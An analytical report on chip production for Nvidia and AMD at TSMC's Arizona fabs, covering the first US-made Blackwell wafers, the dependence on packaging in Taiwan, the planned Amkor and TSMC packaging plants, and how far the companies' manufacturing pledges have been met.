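# AI Chip Production for Nvidia and AMD at TSMC's Arizona Plant

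## What does TSMC make in Arizona, and what was the first Blackwell wafer?

TSMC Arizona is a group of chip factories in north Phoenix owned by TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), the contract manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced chips. It is TSMC's first site outside Taiwan to use anything close to the company's leading technology. The first factory began regular production in late 2024, and its customers include Apple, AMD and Nvidia. Nvidia's orders matter most for artificial intelligence because Nvidia supplies the largest share of the world's accelerators, the processors built to do the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. In October 2025, TSMC and Nvidia celebrated the first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators made in the United States.

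An AI server goes through five steps before it does any work:

1. Design. Engineers at Nvidia or AMD draw up the chip. Neither company owns a factory that could make it.
2. Wafer fabrication. A fab, which is a factory for chips, builds the circuits in layers on a wafer, a 300 mm disc of silicon. Machines deposit a thin film, print a pattern on it with light, etch part of it away and start again, dozens of times over. The finished wafer carries many copies of the same circuit, and each copy is a die.
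3. Packaging. Machines cut the dies apart and connect them into a working processor. A Blackwell data-center processor joins two large dies and surrounds them with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Joining parts this closely goes by the name of advanced packaging, and TSMC's method for Nvidia's accelerators is CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate.
4. Board and rack assembly. Manufacturers such as Foxconn and Wistron mount the processors on boards and fit the boards into racks. A Blackwell rack connects 72 accelerators and 36 of Nvidia's Grace central processors, and weighs two tons, according to AZ Big Media, an Arizona business publisher.
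5. Data center. A cloud company or AI developer installs the racks, supplies power and cooling, and runs models on them.

TSMC's Phoenix site fabricates wafers. So far, that is the only step it performs for Nvidia's accelerators, and the dies go to Taiwan for packaging. Distinguishing these steps matters because press releases use "American-made" for wafers, boards and whole servers.

### One working fab and four to come

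TSMC equips each fab for particular process nodes, which are generations of manufacturing technology. The nodes relevant to Phoenix are, from oldest to newest, N4, N3, N2, A16 and A14. N4 and N3 chips are often called "4-nanometer" and "3-nanometer", though these names long ago stopped referring to any actual dimension on the chip. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area or does the same work with less power. According to NIST, the US standards agency, N2 introduces nanosheet transistors, in which the gate that switches the current wraps around thin sheets of silicon, and A16 keeps those transistors but moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer.

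*TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026) lists the dates TSMC had made public as of December 5, 2026. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026), a July report for the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, adds the dates for moving in equipment.

| Fab | State in December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| First | Producing | N4, since late 2024 |
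| Second | Structure complete since 2025; equipment due from the fourth quarter of 2026 | N3, target second half of 2027 |
| Third | Under construction; equipment due in September 2027 | N2 and A16, target end of the decade |
| Fourth | Early construction | — |
| Fifth | Groundbreaking on December 4, 2026 | No date given |

Only the top row shows output. Volume production here means regular output for sale, not test wafers or a customer's trial of its design on a new line. Apple's chips are the first fab's best-documented product in volume production. GeekRadar reports that Apple puts the number of its chips from the plant at more than 100 million in 2026, for products including iPhones, iPads and watches. That figure counts chips of every size, so it doesn't show how many large accelerator dies the same lines could make.

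The second fab has been built but is not yet producing chips. After construction, TSMC has to install the equipment and tune the line until it reliably makes good chips, and then each customer has to qualify its own design on it. TSMC (2022) expected 3-nanometer production at the second fab in 2026, and NIST later gave 2028. The current target is late 2027, which recovers some of the delay but is still a year or more behind the original plan. The date matters for AI because Rubin, Nvidia's generation after Blackwell, uses a 3-nanometer process, and the Phoenix site has no 3-nanometer line yet.

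TSMC broke ground on the third fab in April 2025 with the commerce secretary in attendance, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Visits TSMC Arizona Fabrication Facility*. A year later, the company confirmed that it had begun the first stages of construction on the fourth fab and its first Arizona packaging plant, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). A14 is further off in Phoenix. TSMC plans to make it there and AMD has said it intends to use it there, but neither has named a year. TSMC's 2028 target is for the A14 process as a whole.

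TSMC's planned spending in Arizona was $12 billion in 2020, according to the company, and about $40 billion for two fabs by December 2022. In 2024 it reached $65 billion for three fabs, with up to $6.6 billion in federal grants under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip-making. TSMC added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion on July 16, 2026, for a total of $265 billion, which is supposed to pay for 12 fabs and packaging plants and a research center. At the groundbreaking on December 4, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, mentioned an additional $100 billion, and President Trump added it to the $265 billion and announced $365 billion. A TSMC spokesperson corrected this the same day, explaining that Wei had meant the July money and that the official figure "remains US$265 billion", according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*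 (2026). A White House official still repeated $365 billion to Reuters, and a White House release dated December 5 also used it, as EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026) reports. The $265 billion figure is the one to use because the money is TSMC's, but it is planned spending, not money already spent.

### The wafer of October 17, 2025

On October 17, 2025, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, signed a wafer on stage in Phoenix with Y.L. Wang, TSMC's vice president of operations. Nvidia's account of the event, *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence*, describes it as the first Blackwell wafer produced on US soil, "representing that Blackwell has reached volume production".

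Huang told the audience that the "single most important chip" was now being made in an American plant, for the first time in recent history, and credited President Trump's vision of reindustrialization. He also called the plant "the most advanced fab". That is fair among contract chipmakers' plants in the United States but wrong for TSMC as a whole. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia begins volume production of Blackwell chips in TSMC’s Arizona fab* (2025) reports that the 4-nanometer process was two generations behind the company's newest. This hardly matters for Blackwell, which Nvidia designed for a 4-nanometer process.

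Ray Chuang, who runs TSMC Arizona, celebrated "delivering the first U.S.-made NVIDIA Blackwell chip" only a few years after the company arrived in the state. David Keller, head of TSMC North America, said the Arizona plant would produce thousands of Blackwell chips and named AI demand as a main reason for the expansion, AZ Big Media reported. Keller's forecast was the closest anyone came that day to giving a quantity, but he did not specify a time period.

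Nvidia did not say which Blackwell chip was on the wafer, but it was probably a data-center die, judging by the reported process name and transistor count. The Blackwell family includes both the two-die processors that AI companies buy by the rack and graphics cards for gaming PCs. AZ Big Media describes the process as a custom version of TSMC's N4P. Peddie, an analyst of the graphics-chip industry, calls it 4NP, which is Nvidia's name for its customized 4-nanometer process. He also mentions 208 billion transistors, the count for the two-die data-center processor.

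Nvidia wrote in its post that the wafer "will go through a complex process of layering, patterning, etching and dicing" before it takes shape as a chip. Dicing does come later, but layering, patterning and etching are what a fab does to a wafer, and a wafer that hadn't been through them would be blank, with nothing of Blackwell on it. TechInformed repeated the sentence as a description of the signed wafer. The writer at Nvidia was probably explaining how chips are made in general and used the wrong tense, since two executives would be unlikely to travel to Phoenix to sign a blank wafer. Still, the post cannot be right both that this was a Blackwell wafer and that all this work remained to be done, which is a reason to be careful with its other claims.

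Two companies with much to lose from a false statement said publicly that Fab 21, TSMC's name for the Arizona site, was making Blackwell silicon, and there is no good reason to doubt it. The more important claim is that the site had reached volume production, which is a later stage than a first wafer. Nvidia announced both on the same day and used the same wafer as evidence. It did not publish a wafer count or a shipping date, so it is unclear how much the site was making.

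### Two more "firsts"

Nvidia had made much the same announcement six months earlier, in April 2025, when it wrote that Blackwell chips "have started production" at TSMC's Phoenix plants. Nvidia never explained the gap, but the two statements are compatible. An advanced wafer spends around three months or more in a fab, and the first wafers from a new line usually serve to test the process and qualify the customer's design. April may therefore be when wafers entered the line, and October when the companies had one they were willing to show. In April, American-made chips were not yet on their way to customers.

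The third milestone came on July 27, 2026, when reports appeared that TSMC had made the first GB300 silicon in Arizona. GB300 is Nvidia's Grace Blackwell Ultra product, which combines Blackwell Ultra accelerators with a Grace central processor, so the silicon would be Blackwell Ultra dies. GB300 systems had been on sale since 2025, with chips from Taiwan. The reports named a specific data-center product, which Nvidia had not done in October.

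The reports that the first US-made GB300 GPUs have come off the line in Arizona are really one report. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026), on the hardware site Wccftech, credits the Commercial Times, a Taiwanese business newspaper. *消息称英伟达首批美国制造的GB300 GPU下线，封装本土化仍待补齐* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家, also credits the Commercial Times, but it probably drew on Saleem's article, which it follows closely, down to an aside about bringing N2 and A16 to the US by 2028. (TSMC's own target for those nodes in Phoenix is the end of the decade.) A longer article on another Chinese site, 快科技's *改写半导体供应链版图！首片美国制造英伟达GB300 AI芯片亮相* (2026), attributes the news to "media reports" and the commentary to unnamed industry insiders, and spends a paragraph on which Taiwanese equipment suppliers stand to profit. None of the three quotes Nvidia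 or TSMC.

The July 27 reports of an American-made GB300 chip may also have confused the chip with a circuit board. *Wistron launches first US-made Nvidia GB300 compute baseboard* (Lee, 2026) reports that on July 21 the Taiwanese manufacturer Wistron opened a plant in Fort Worth, Texas, and began mass production there of the first American-made GB300 compute baseboard, the circuit board that carries the processors. Baseboards belong to the assembly step, so their production in Texas doesn't show where the silicon was made. The headline of a report on the opening by Taiwan's Central News Agency, *緯創達拉斯新廠開幕 生產全美第一片輝達GB300基板* (CNA, 2026), refers to the "first piece" of GB300 board made in the US. A week later, 快科技 reported the "first piece" of American-made GB300 chip. However, the July 27 reports also specify Fab 21, the 4-nanometer process and the return trip to Taiwan for packaging, none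 of which relates to a board factory in Texas. The story is plausible and fits what Nvidia had been announcing since 2025, but it rests on a single newspaper's report, which neither company has confirmed and which gives no quantity.

### Do Arizona's yields match Taiwan's?

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work, and poor yield was an obvious risk for a new workforce in a new country. The evidence that Arizona avoided this problem comes from people with an interest in saying so. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*, which accompanied the July 2026 expansion, describes the first fab's N4 yields as "comparable to TSMC's facilities in Taiwan" but gives no percentage. The city does not measure yields, so the claim presumably came from TSMC, and the city published it alongside congratulations from the governor and the mayor. Chen's report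 that the first fab was contributing to profits by July 2026 provides some indirect support. A fab that scrapped much of its output would struggle to do that, although high prices and subsidies would help.

Even a true statement about N4 in general may leave the accelerators out of account, because yield depends heavily on the size of the die. In the simplest textbook model the share of good dies is

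Y = e^(−A·D)

where A is the area of the die and D the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one plant has 0.05 defects per square centimeter and another has 0.1. For a phone chip of 1 square centimeter the yields come out at about 95% and 90%, which most people would call comparable. A Blackwell data-center die measures roughly 8 square centimeters, and there the same two plants would get about 67% and 45%. Nvidia can rescue some flawed dies by switching off the damaged parts, so real losses are smaller than that. But if the comparison with Taiwan rests mainly on Apple's chips, it could hold for them and still hide a sizeable difference for Nvidia's. Neither company has published a yield for Blackwell dies from Phoenix.

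## Why do Nvidia's Arizona-made dies go to Taiwan, and when could that end?

Nvidia's Arizona-made dies go to Taiwan because it is the only place where TSMC does the kind of packaging that Nvidia's data-center processors need. A working Blackwell die can't run a model until packaging puts memory beside it and connects its contacts, which are too small and close together for any circuit board, to larger, more widely spaced ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, every Blackwell die from the Arizona fab was still being shipped roughly 7,000 miles to Taiwan in July 2026. The earliest announced date for an alternative in Arizona is early 2028, and that date may cover only part of the packaging.

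A few months earlier, the electronics trade site SemiMedia had written that Arizona's chips for Apple and Nvidia "largely" went back to Taiwan. Tom's Hardware puts the share at 100%. Nothing published since July suggests a change, and TSMC's own Arizona packaging plant was still in early construction in December 2026, so the dies almost certainly still go to Taiwan.

### From wafer to processor

1. Wafer test. Needles touch the contacts of each die while a tester sends signals through it and records which dies work.
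2. Dicing. Machines add microscopic bumps of solder to the contacts, grind the wafer thinner from the back and cut the dies apart. By Tom's Hardware's account the cutting happens after the flight, so Phoenix ships whole wafers.
3. Chip on wafer. A machine sets two compute dies side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring that TSMC also builds in wafer form, and places eight HBM stacks next to them. Heat melts the solder, and resin fills the gaps.
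4. On substrate. A saw cuts the interposer wafer into modules, one per processor. Each module goes onto a substrate, a laminate of resin and copper that fans the tiny connections out to a spacing a circuit board can match.
5. Final test. Testers run the finished processor hot and at full speed, and Nvidia sorts the survivors by how much of each one works.

The third and fourth steps together make up CoWoS. They can take place in different factories, which matters for the American plans.

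### Why ordinary packaging won't do

A lithography machine can print an area of at most 26 by 33 mm in one exposure, and a Blackwell data-center die is close to that limit. The processor therefore has two dies, which must exchange about 10 terabytes of data a second for software to treat them as one chip. Each stack of HBM3e, the memory Blackwell uses, has 1,024 data lines, so the processor's eight stacks need 8,192 lines and together deliver up to 8 terabytes a second.

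Ordinary packaging attaches a die straight to the substrate with solder bumps about 0.13 mm apart, which is too coarse for so many wires. On a CoWoS interposer, the bumps are roughly 0.04 mm apart, so about ten times as many fit in the same area. The older version, CoWoS-S, puts everything on one large slab of silicon, which gets fragile and expensive as it grows. Blackwell uses CoWoS-L (local silicon interconnect). TSMC embeds small silicon bridges only where two neighboring parts need very dense wiring, and makes the rest of the interposer from resin and copper.

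Some Blackwell products need none of this. The RTX Pro 6000, a card for workstations and servers, has a single large die and gets its data from ordinary graphics memory soldered to the board around it. It manages about 1.8 terabytes a second, less than a quarter of what eight HBM stacks deliver, and conventional packaging is good enough. A die for that card can skip the queue for CoWoS, wherever TSMC made it. (Skipping CoWoS doesn't guarantee that the packaging happens in America, of course.)

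### How packaging can hold back output

Part of the difficulty is that a typical substrate expands more than silicon when heated, by about 15 parts per million per °C compared with about 3. When a module 50 mm across cools by 200 °C after soldering, the substrate would shrink by about 0.12 mm more than the silicon on top of it if it were free to move. Because the solder holds them together, the package bends instead, which can crack joints.

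Losses also add up across the ten parts in each module, two compute dies and eight memory stacks. One bad joint can ruin two good compute dies and a great deal of expensive memory. If each placement succeeds 99.5% of the time, about 95% of modules come out intact. At 99%, about 90% do. These rates are illustrative, since TSMC doesn't publish its real ones.

A Blackwell interposer measures about 28 square centimeters, including the gaps between parts, so a round wafer has room for about 16 of them. A wafer from the fab holds roughly 60 compute dies. If two-thirds of those work, they are enough for 20 processors at two dies each, which is more than will fit on a single interposer wafer. Better yields in Phoenix would therefore create more work for the packaging lines.

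The number of processors Nvidia can finish is

N = min(D/2, P, H/8)

where D is the number of working dies, P the number of packages the CoWoS lines can turn out and H the number of HBM stacks. If P is the smallest term, doubling D adds nothing except a pile of dies waiting for packages.

There is good evidence that packaging has at times limited the supply of chips. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told analysts on July 16, 2026 that packaging capacity was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), and TSMC, as the supplier, has little reason to make this up. *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that packaging rather than wafers has sometimes capped Nvidia's shipments. But wafers have been short too. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September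 that CoWoS packaging was still scarce, as were wafers on TSMC's two newest nodes.

TSMC is adding most of its new capacity in Taiwan. It was running two packaging plants at Chiayi, in the south, when a government minister announced three more there, according to The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi*. The packages are also getting bigger, which uses up capacity faster. Only about ten packages of five times the single-exposure limit fit on a wafer. In October 2026 Wei said that TSMC was producing packages of that size in volume and developing versions of nine and 14 times the limit, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026).

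### High-bandwidth memory

If CoWoS moved to Arizona, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would still have to be imported. Each HBM stack in Blackwell products has eight or 12 memory dies, connected by wires running vertically through the silicon. Tom's Hardware reports that in July 2026 all HBM stacks came from SK hynix and Samsung plants in South Korea or from Micron plants in Taiwan and Japan, and that no American facility made or packaged any. The substrates also come mostly from Japan and Taiwan.

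The American HBM project with a firm date is SK hynix's $3.87 billion packaging plant in West Lafayette, Indiana. The company began initial work in April 2026 and aims to mass-produce HBM4E and HBM5, two later generations, there in the second half of 2028. The plant will assemble stacks, but the memory dies inside them will presumably still come from South Korea. Micron, the only American company that makes HBM, announced in June 2025 that it would bring HBM packaging to the United States, but without a firm date.

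### The plants that could replace the trip

Four of the five projects below are in the Phoenix area. All five are plans or building sites.

| Project | State in December 2026 | Planned spending | Production target | Named customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amkor, Peoria, phase one | Under construction; building due mid-2027 | $12 billion for both phases | Early 2028 | Apple, Nvidia |
| Amkor, Peoria, phase two | Construction due late 2027 to end of 2029 | Included above | No date | None |
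| TSMC, first packaging plant | Early construction | Part of $265 billion | Before 2029 | None |
| TSMC, second packaging plant | Planned | Part of $265 billion | No date | None |
| SK hynix, Indiana | Early construction | $3.87 billion | Second half of 2028 | None |

Amkor Technology packages and tests chips made by other companies, and is the largest such firm based in the United States. Its planned spending in Peoria, a city northwest of Phoenix, was $2 billion in 2023 and $7 billion when it broke ground in October 2025. On September 8, 2026, Amkor raised it to about $12 billion. The first phase will have 33,000 square meters of cleanroom, the filtered space that houses the machines, and the second will add 60,000. The planned total is about a third more than the 2025 plan's maximum of 70,000.

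Amkor attributes the growth to customer commitments that already exceed phase one's capacity, but doesn't name the customers. Its announcement describes the campus, in the present tense, as the first American site where a contract packager does advanced packaging in high volume, although no production has started there. Amkor expects to finish building phase two by the end of 2029, but hasn't said when production would begin. Phase one's schedule allows at least several months between a finished building and the first output, and a similar gap would push phase two's first output into 2030.

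The US government is helping to pay for Amkor's project, with roughly $400 million under the CHIPS Act. The proposed grant "would enable end-to-end chip production" in the United States, according to the subtitle of the US Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Preliminary Terms with Amkor Technology*. That could be true of a phone processor, but it leaves out the memory that an accelerator needs. Phase two may not qualify for the federal tax credit for chip plants, now 35%. Tom's Hardware notes that the credit excludes projects that start construction after December 31, 2026, and phase two is due to start about a year after that. It may still qualify if the tax authorities treat the campus as a single project begun in 2025. Amkor doesn't discuss this in its announcement.

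### What Nvidia and TSMC have agreed with Amkor

Nvidia first supported Amkor's Peoria plant publicly in a statement for the groundbreaking, in which Jensen Huang called it "a defining milestone." I-Connect007's *Amkor Technology Breaks Ground on New Semiconductor Advanced Packaging and Test Campus* includes his statement along with others from Apple and TSMC. Financial support followed on July 23, 2026, but press reports disagree about how much of the money comes in advance. Stanciuc describes a prepayment of $1.5 billion, while Reuters' *Nvidia, Amkor strike $1.5 billion chip packaging deal* describes a $1.5 billion agreement that includes a prepayment. The companies' own text, Amkor's *$1.5 Billion Multi-Year Advanced Packaging and Development Agreement* (2026), supports Reuters' account because it applies the figure to the whole agreement and gives no size for the prepayment. Some of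 the money may therefore depend on work that Amkor has yet to do.

The agreement covers joint development and capacity, and includes Amkor's plants in both Asia and the United States. It does not name a product or a volume. But Nvidia probably intends to use the building, since it is paying before construction is finished, and this is firmer evidence of its intentions than Huang's statement.

TSMC had signed its own agreement with Amkor five weeks earlier, on June 16. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026) reports that the agreement runs for ten years. Under the agreement's framework, TSMC will buy packaging and testing from Amkor, according to Evertiq's *TSMC partners with Amkor to accelerate advanced packaging in US* (2026). Either Nvidia or TSMC could therefore order packaging for a Blackwell successor in Peoria.

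Amkor may do only part of CoWoS. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, cites Commercial Times reports that TSMC's Arizona plant will handle the chip-on-wafer step and leave the on-substrate step to Amkor. If so, the opening of Amkor's plant in early 2028 won't by itself end the trip to Taiwan. Nvidia's dies would still need a chip-on-wafer line, and the only ones are in Taiwan until TSMC has one running in Phoenix. Wafers could fly to Taiwan and come back as modules for Amkor to finish, which would shift some work to Arizona without removing the dependence on Taiwan.

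However, Amkor promises "full turnkey" packaging and testing in the United States, where a customer hands over wafers and gets back finished parts. That could include the whole sequence for some products. Neither company has said whether it includes CoWoS-L.

### TSMC's own plant

Reports have differed over time on what TSMC's first Arizona packaging plant will do. An early Commercial Times report, summarized by TrendForce, said the plant would focus on SoIC, which bonds dies on top of one another, and concluded that CoWoS would still rely on Taiwan. A Blackwell processor has its compute dies side by side, so a plant with only SoIC couldn't package it. According to TrendForce, later reports added chip-on-wafer and linked the plant to the third fab.

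In April 2026, Kevin Zhang, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, told reporters that the company was "aggressively expanding" CoWoS and 3D-IC (vertical stacking) in Arizona, with initial production before 2029, according to t.media. His statement is more definite than the earlier leaks, and it deserves more weight because it is newer and comes from the company. But "initial production" could mean a small first line, and it could start as late as December 2028.

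According to TrendForce, the second plant is meant for CoPoS, a successor to CoWoS that wastes less area on big packages because it uses large rectangular panels instead of round wafers. TSMC intends to build more packaging plants after that. The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) lists four additional facilities under the July investment, and Wei told analysts that "four or more" included both wafer fabs and packaging. Neither source said how many of each there would be, and Wei said there was no firm schedule.

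Nvidia could in principle avoid the wait by having Intel package the dies, since Intel already runs advanced packaging at scale in New Mexico. Wei welcomed the competition in July because packaging done elsewhere lets TSMC sell more wafers. But Nvidia did not include Intel in its list of manufacturing partners that month.

### How many accelerators could Arizona package?

Neither Amkor nor TSMC has published a capacity figure. Cleanroom area isn't enough to estimate processor output, which also depends on which machines are installed and how much of the space Apple takes. The number of interposer wafers per month would be a better guide to AI supply than the rise from $7 billion to $12 billion. At 16 processors a wafer, every 1,000 wafers a month would be enough for about 190,000 Blackwell-sized processors a year before losses. For the larger packages that TSMC now makes, at ten a wafer,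 it would be enough for 120,000.

GeekRadar notes that TSMC also did not specify in its December 2026 statement which packaging lines will handle which chips. Amkor has not assigned any part of Peoria to accelerators. Based on the announced dates, Tom's Hardware expects the whole Blackwell family, and probably the first generation of Rubin, to finish their commercial lives without a fully domestic production route, so the Blackwell dies now made in Phoenix will probably never be packaged on an American CoWoS line.

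## What have Nvidia and AMD promised to make in America, and what have they delivered?

Nvidia has promised to make far more in America than AMD has, and it has delivered more. By December 2026, TSMC was making Blackwell wafers for Nvidia in Phoenix, and a partner's plant in Texas was making GB300 boards. AMD had confirmed only that it had validated a server processor in Arizona. Neither company has published how many chips it has received from TSMC's Arizona plant.

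### Nvidia's half-trillion-dollar pledge

On April 14, 2025, Nvidia announced that its partners would build AI supercomputers, its name for racks of linked accelerators, "entirely in the U.S." It planned to produce up to half a trillion dollars of AI infrastructure there within four years, working with five companies. TSMC would make Blackwell chips in Phoenix, and Amkor and the Taiwanese company SPIL would package and test chips in Arizona. Foxconn would build supercomputers in Houston, and Wistron would build them in Dallas. Nvidia expected mass production at both Texas plants to ramp up in 12 to 15 months, between April and July 2026.

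The half-trillion dollars is the value of the equipment that these companies would produce, not money that Nvidia would spend on factories. Many reports blurred this distinction. AP News' *Nvidia plans to manufacture AI chips in the US* (2025) described the factory space as part of "an investment" that would produce the infrastructure. The White House's *TRUMP EFFECT* (2025) correctly called it a pledge to produce, but omitted the words "up to" and celebrated trillions of dollars in "new investments". Because "up to" sets no minimum, Nvidia could produce a tenth of the amount and still be within its wording.

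The pledge has also become looser since. In a July 2026 status post, updated on August 5, Nvidia repeated the $500 billion figure but gave no deadline. It no longer listed SPIL among its partners, and it added three makers of optical parts, Corning, Lumentum and Coherent. SPIL may still be involved, because Nvidia described its partners as "including" the companies it listed. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia was still describing the $500 billion as a plan, according to 自由時報's *輝達攜台積電、鴻海、緯創擴大美國AI製造* (2026).

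| Partner and site | Work promised in April 2025 | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Phoenix | Blackwell chips | Making wafers in volume; no quantity published |
| Wistron, Fort Worth | Supercomputers | Open since July 21, 2026; making GB300 boards |
| Foxconn, Houston | Supercomputers | Under construction in August 2026; first containers due early 2027 |
| Amkor, Peoria | Packaging and testing | Under construction; production due early 2028 |
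| SPIL, Arizona | Packaging and testing | Missing from Nvidia's July 2026 partner list |

### Wistron's plant in Fort Worth

Wistron's plant, in Fort Worth rather than neighboring Dallas, opened a week after the 15 months ran out and was already producing. It covers 324,000 square feet (about 30,100 square meters) and has two manufacturing cells, according to Nvidia's *Built in Fort Worth*. One makes the GB300 superchip, and the other will make its successor, Vera Rubin. Wistron planned to reach tens of thousands of boards a month during 2026, but neither Wistron nor Nvidia has published the rate the plant has reached.

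Wistron's Fort Worth plant builds "superchips", which are circuit boards fitted with processors that arrive finished and packaged. The plant makes no silicon, though The Next Web's *Nvidia supplier Wistron opens $700m Texas factory to build Grace Blackwell superchips* treats it as a boost for "US-made chips". The first boards almost certainly carried dies from Taiwan. Wistron was already mass-producing them on July 21, six days before the reports of the first GB300 silicon from Arizona, and that silicon still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Nvidia has not said whether Wistron has since used any Arizona dies in its boards.

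The plant had created more than 500 jobs by July, and Nvidia expected 1,000 by the end of the year. IT之家's account of Nvidia's December announcement still gives the number as more than 500. The plant had probably not reached 1,000 by then, since Nvidia would likely have mentioned it, although "more than 500" doesn't rule that out.

### Foxconn's plant in Houston

Foxconn's progress is harder to establish, because the company has several operations in Houston and the descriptions conflict. *Foxconn to deploy humanoid robots at Houston AI server plant* (Reuters, October 2025) describes a plant that "produces AI servers for Nvidia". But TechInformed reported the same month that Foxconn was using Nvidia's software to design and simulate a 242,287-square-foot facility in Houston, which suggests it had not been built yet. Nine months later, Nvidia wrote that Foxconn "is building" a factory there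 for Nvidia AI systems, including GB300 tray modules, which slide into a rack.

Nvidia's post may be out of date on Foxconn, because it still had a passage about Wistron's plant in the future tense after Nvidia added the news that the plant had opened. However, *Wistron opens first US mass-production plant* (Lee, 2026) called Wistron's the first American mass-production plant among the contract manufacturers that build Nvidia's servers. If that is right, Foxconn's new factory was not in mass production by July 21, 2026, and Foxconn missed the date that Wistron roughly met. The 2025 servers probably came from an older Foxconn building or were made in small numbers.

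In December 2026, Nvidia added modular data centers to its plans for the Houston site. Foxconn will build them there in shipping containers, with Vera Rubin equipment installed and tested inside, IT之家 reports. Nvidia expects the first in early 2027 and thinks customers could have one running within 14 days of their site being ready. This plan doesn't show whether the GB300 lines are running.

In July 2026, Foxconn was spending $71.9 million on an AI server plant on Fairbanks North Houston Road in Houston, with completion due in early 2027. The Real Deal's *Foxconn to pour $72M into Apple AI server manufacturing facility in Houston* (2026) links that expansion to servers for Apple, so the building permit could be mistaken for progress on Nvidia's or AMD's promises.

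### How much of the $500 billion exists?

Nvidia does not appear to have published any figure for its progress toward $500 billion, or any rule for what counts. Its July post cites an estimate by Public First, a consultancy, that demand for AI driven by Nvidia will add $485 billion to American GDP in 2026. That estimate doesn't measure progress toward the $500 billion, because it covers effects across the whole economy, including data centers full of imported racks. Similarly, the 300,000 manufacturing jobs in the subheading of Nvidia's December release are what all projected American data center investment in 2026 "could support", whoever builds the equipment.

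A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. Jensen Huang said in Fort Worth that a GB300 system costs $4 million. A rack has 36 Grace processors, so if each board carries one of them, a rack needs 36 boards. The monthly value of the racks that a plant can supply is then

V = (B/36) × $4 million

where B is the number of boards a month. At 10,000 boards, the bottom of Wistron's planned range, V is about $1.1 billion, or $13 billion a year. Producing $500 billion between August 2026 and April 2029, when the original four years end, would take about $15 billion a month and some 136,000 boards. Vera Rubin racks will probably cost more, which would bring the number of boards down. Still, Nvidia would need Wistron to reach the top of its range, Foxconn to open, and probably more plants after that.

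This method also overstates the total, because it counts the full price of each rack as Texas output even though the processors and memory came from Asia. Counting only the value added by American plants would give a much smaller figure. The calculation still shows why "investment" is the wrong word for the pledge. At 10,000 boards a month, Fort Worth could supply the boards for $700 million of racks in less than three weeks, and that amount equals the entire investment Nvidia reports in connection with the plant.

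### AMD's plans for EPYC

AMD's commitments are smaller and concern a different kind of chip, its EPYC line of central processors for servers. A central processor runs the operating system, fetches data from storage and the network, and sends the heavy arithmetic to the accelerators. AI agents have raised demand for central processors because an agent spends part of its time running ordinary software, such as a code compiler or a database. Chen (2026), in *AMD's latest 2nm-EPYC rollout signals broader role for CPUs*, sees their importance growing, and AMD, which sells them, makes the same argument. But a data center can't replace missing accelerators with EPYC processors, so even a large output of EPYC in Arizona would add little computing capacity for frontier models.

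AMD was planning production in Phoenix before Donald Trump returned to office. Culpium's *AMD to Make High-Performance Chips at TSMC Arizona Next Year* reported the plan early and expected the wafers to go back to Taiwan for packaging. In April 2025, AMD announced the "successful bring up and validation" of fifth-generation EPYC at the Arizona fab. Bring-up means powering on the first chips from a line and getting them to run software. In validation, engineers check that the chips meet their specifications across a range of temperatures, voltages and workloads. Both steps come before regular production. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said the company was ready for regular production.

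TSMC's Arizona plant would be the first in the United States to make AMD's current server chips. GlobalFoundries made the dies for AMD's first EPYC processors in upstate New York in 2017, so Reuters' *AMD set to produce its CPU chip at TSMC plant in Arizona* was wrong to call this the first time that AMD's products would be made in the country. The current chips would also be only partly American. A fifth-generation EPYC has up to 16 compute dies around a central input-output die. The Phoenix site can make the 4-nanometer compute dies, but it doesn't offer the older 6-nanometer process used for the central die.

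In July 2025, AMD chief executive Lisa Su expected the first Arizona chips by the end of that year. It is unclear whether they arrived, because AMD does not appear to have announced a shipment, a customer or a quantity. GeekRadar reports that in December 2026 AMD was still describing fifth-generation EPYC as brought up and validated in Phoenix, which it had already announced 20 months earlier. If AMD had been selling Arizona processors in large numbers, it would have had good reason to mention it at a groundbreaking attended by the president. AMD may have made small shipments, but there is not enough evidence to count them as delivered.

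The sixth generation, codenamed Venice, uses TSMC's 2-nanometer process. AMD (2026) announced on May 21 that production was ramping up in Taiwan, "with future plans" to do the same in Arizona. It launched the processors in July and repeated the Arizona plan in December, again without a date. TSMC's target for 2-nanometer production in Phoenix is the end of the decade. AMD has released a new EPYC generation about every two years, so Venice would probably no longer be the newest by the time Arizona started making it. AMD's latest plan, to use A14 in Phoenix for future high-performance products, is even further off, and AMD hasn't said which products it means.

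### No Instinct production, and $10 billion for Taiwan

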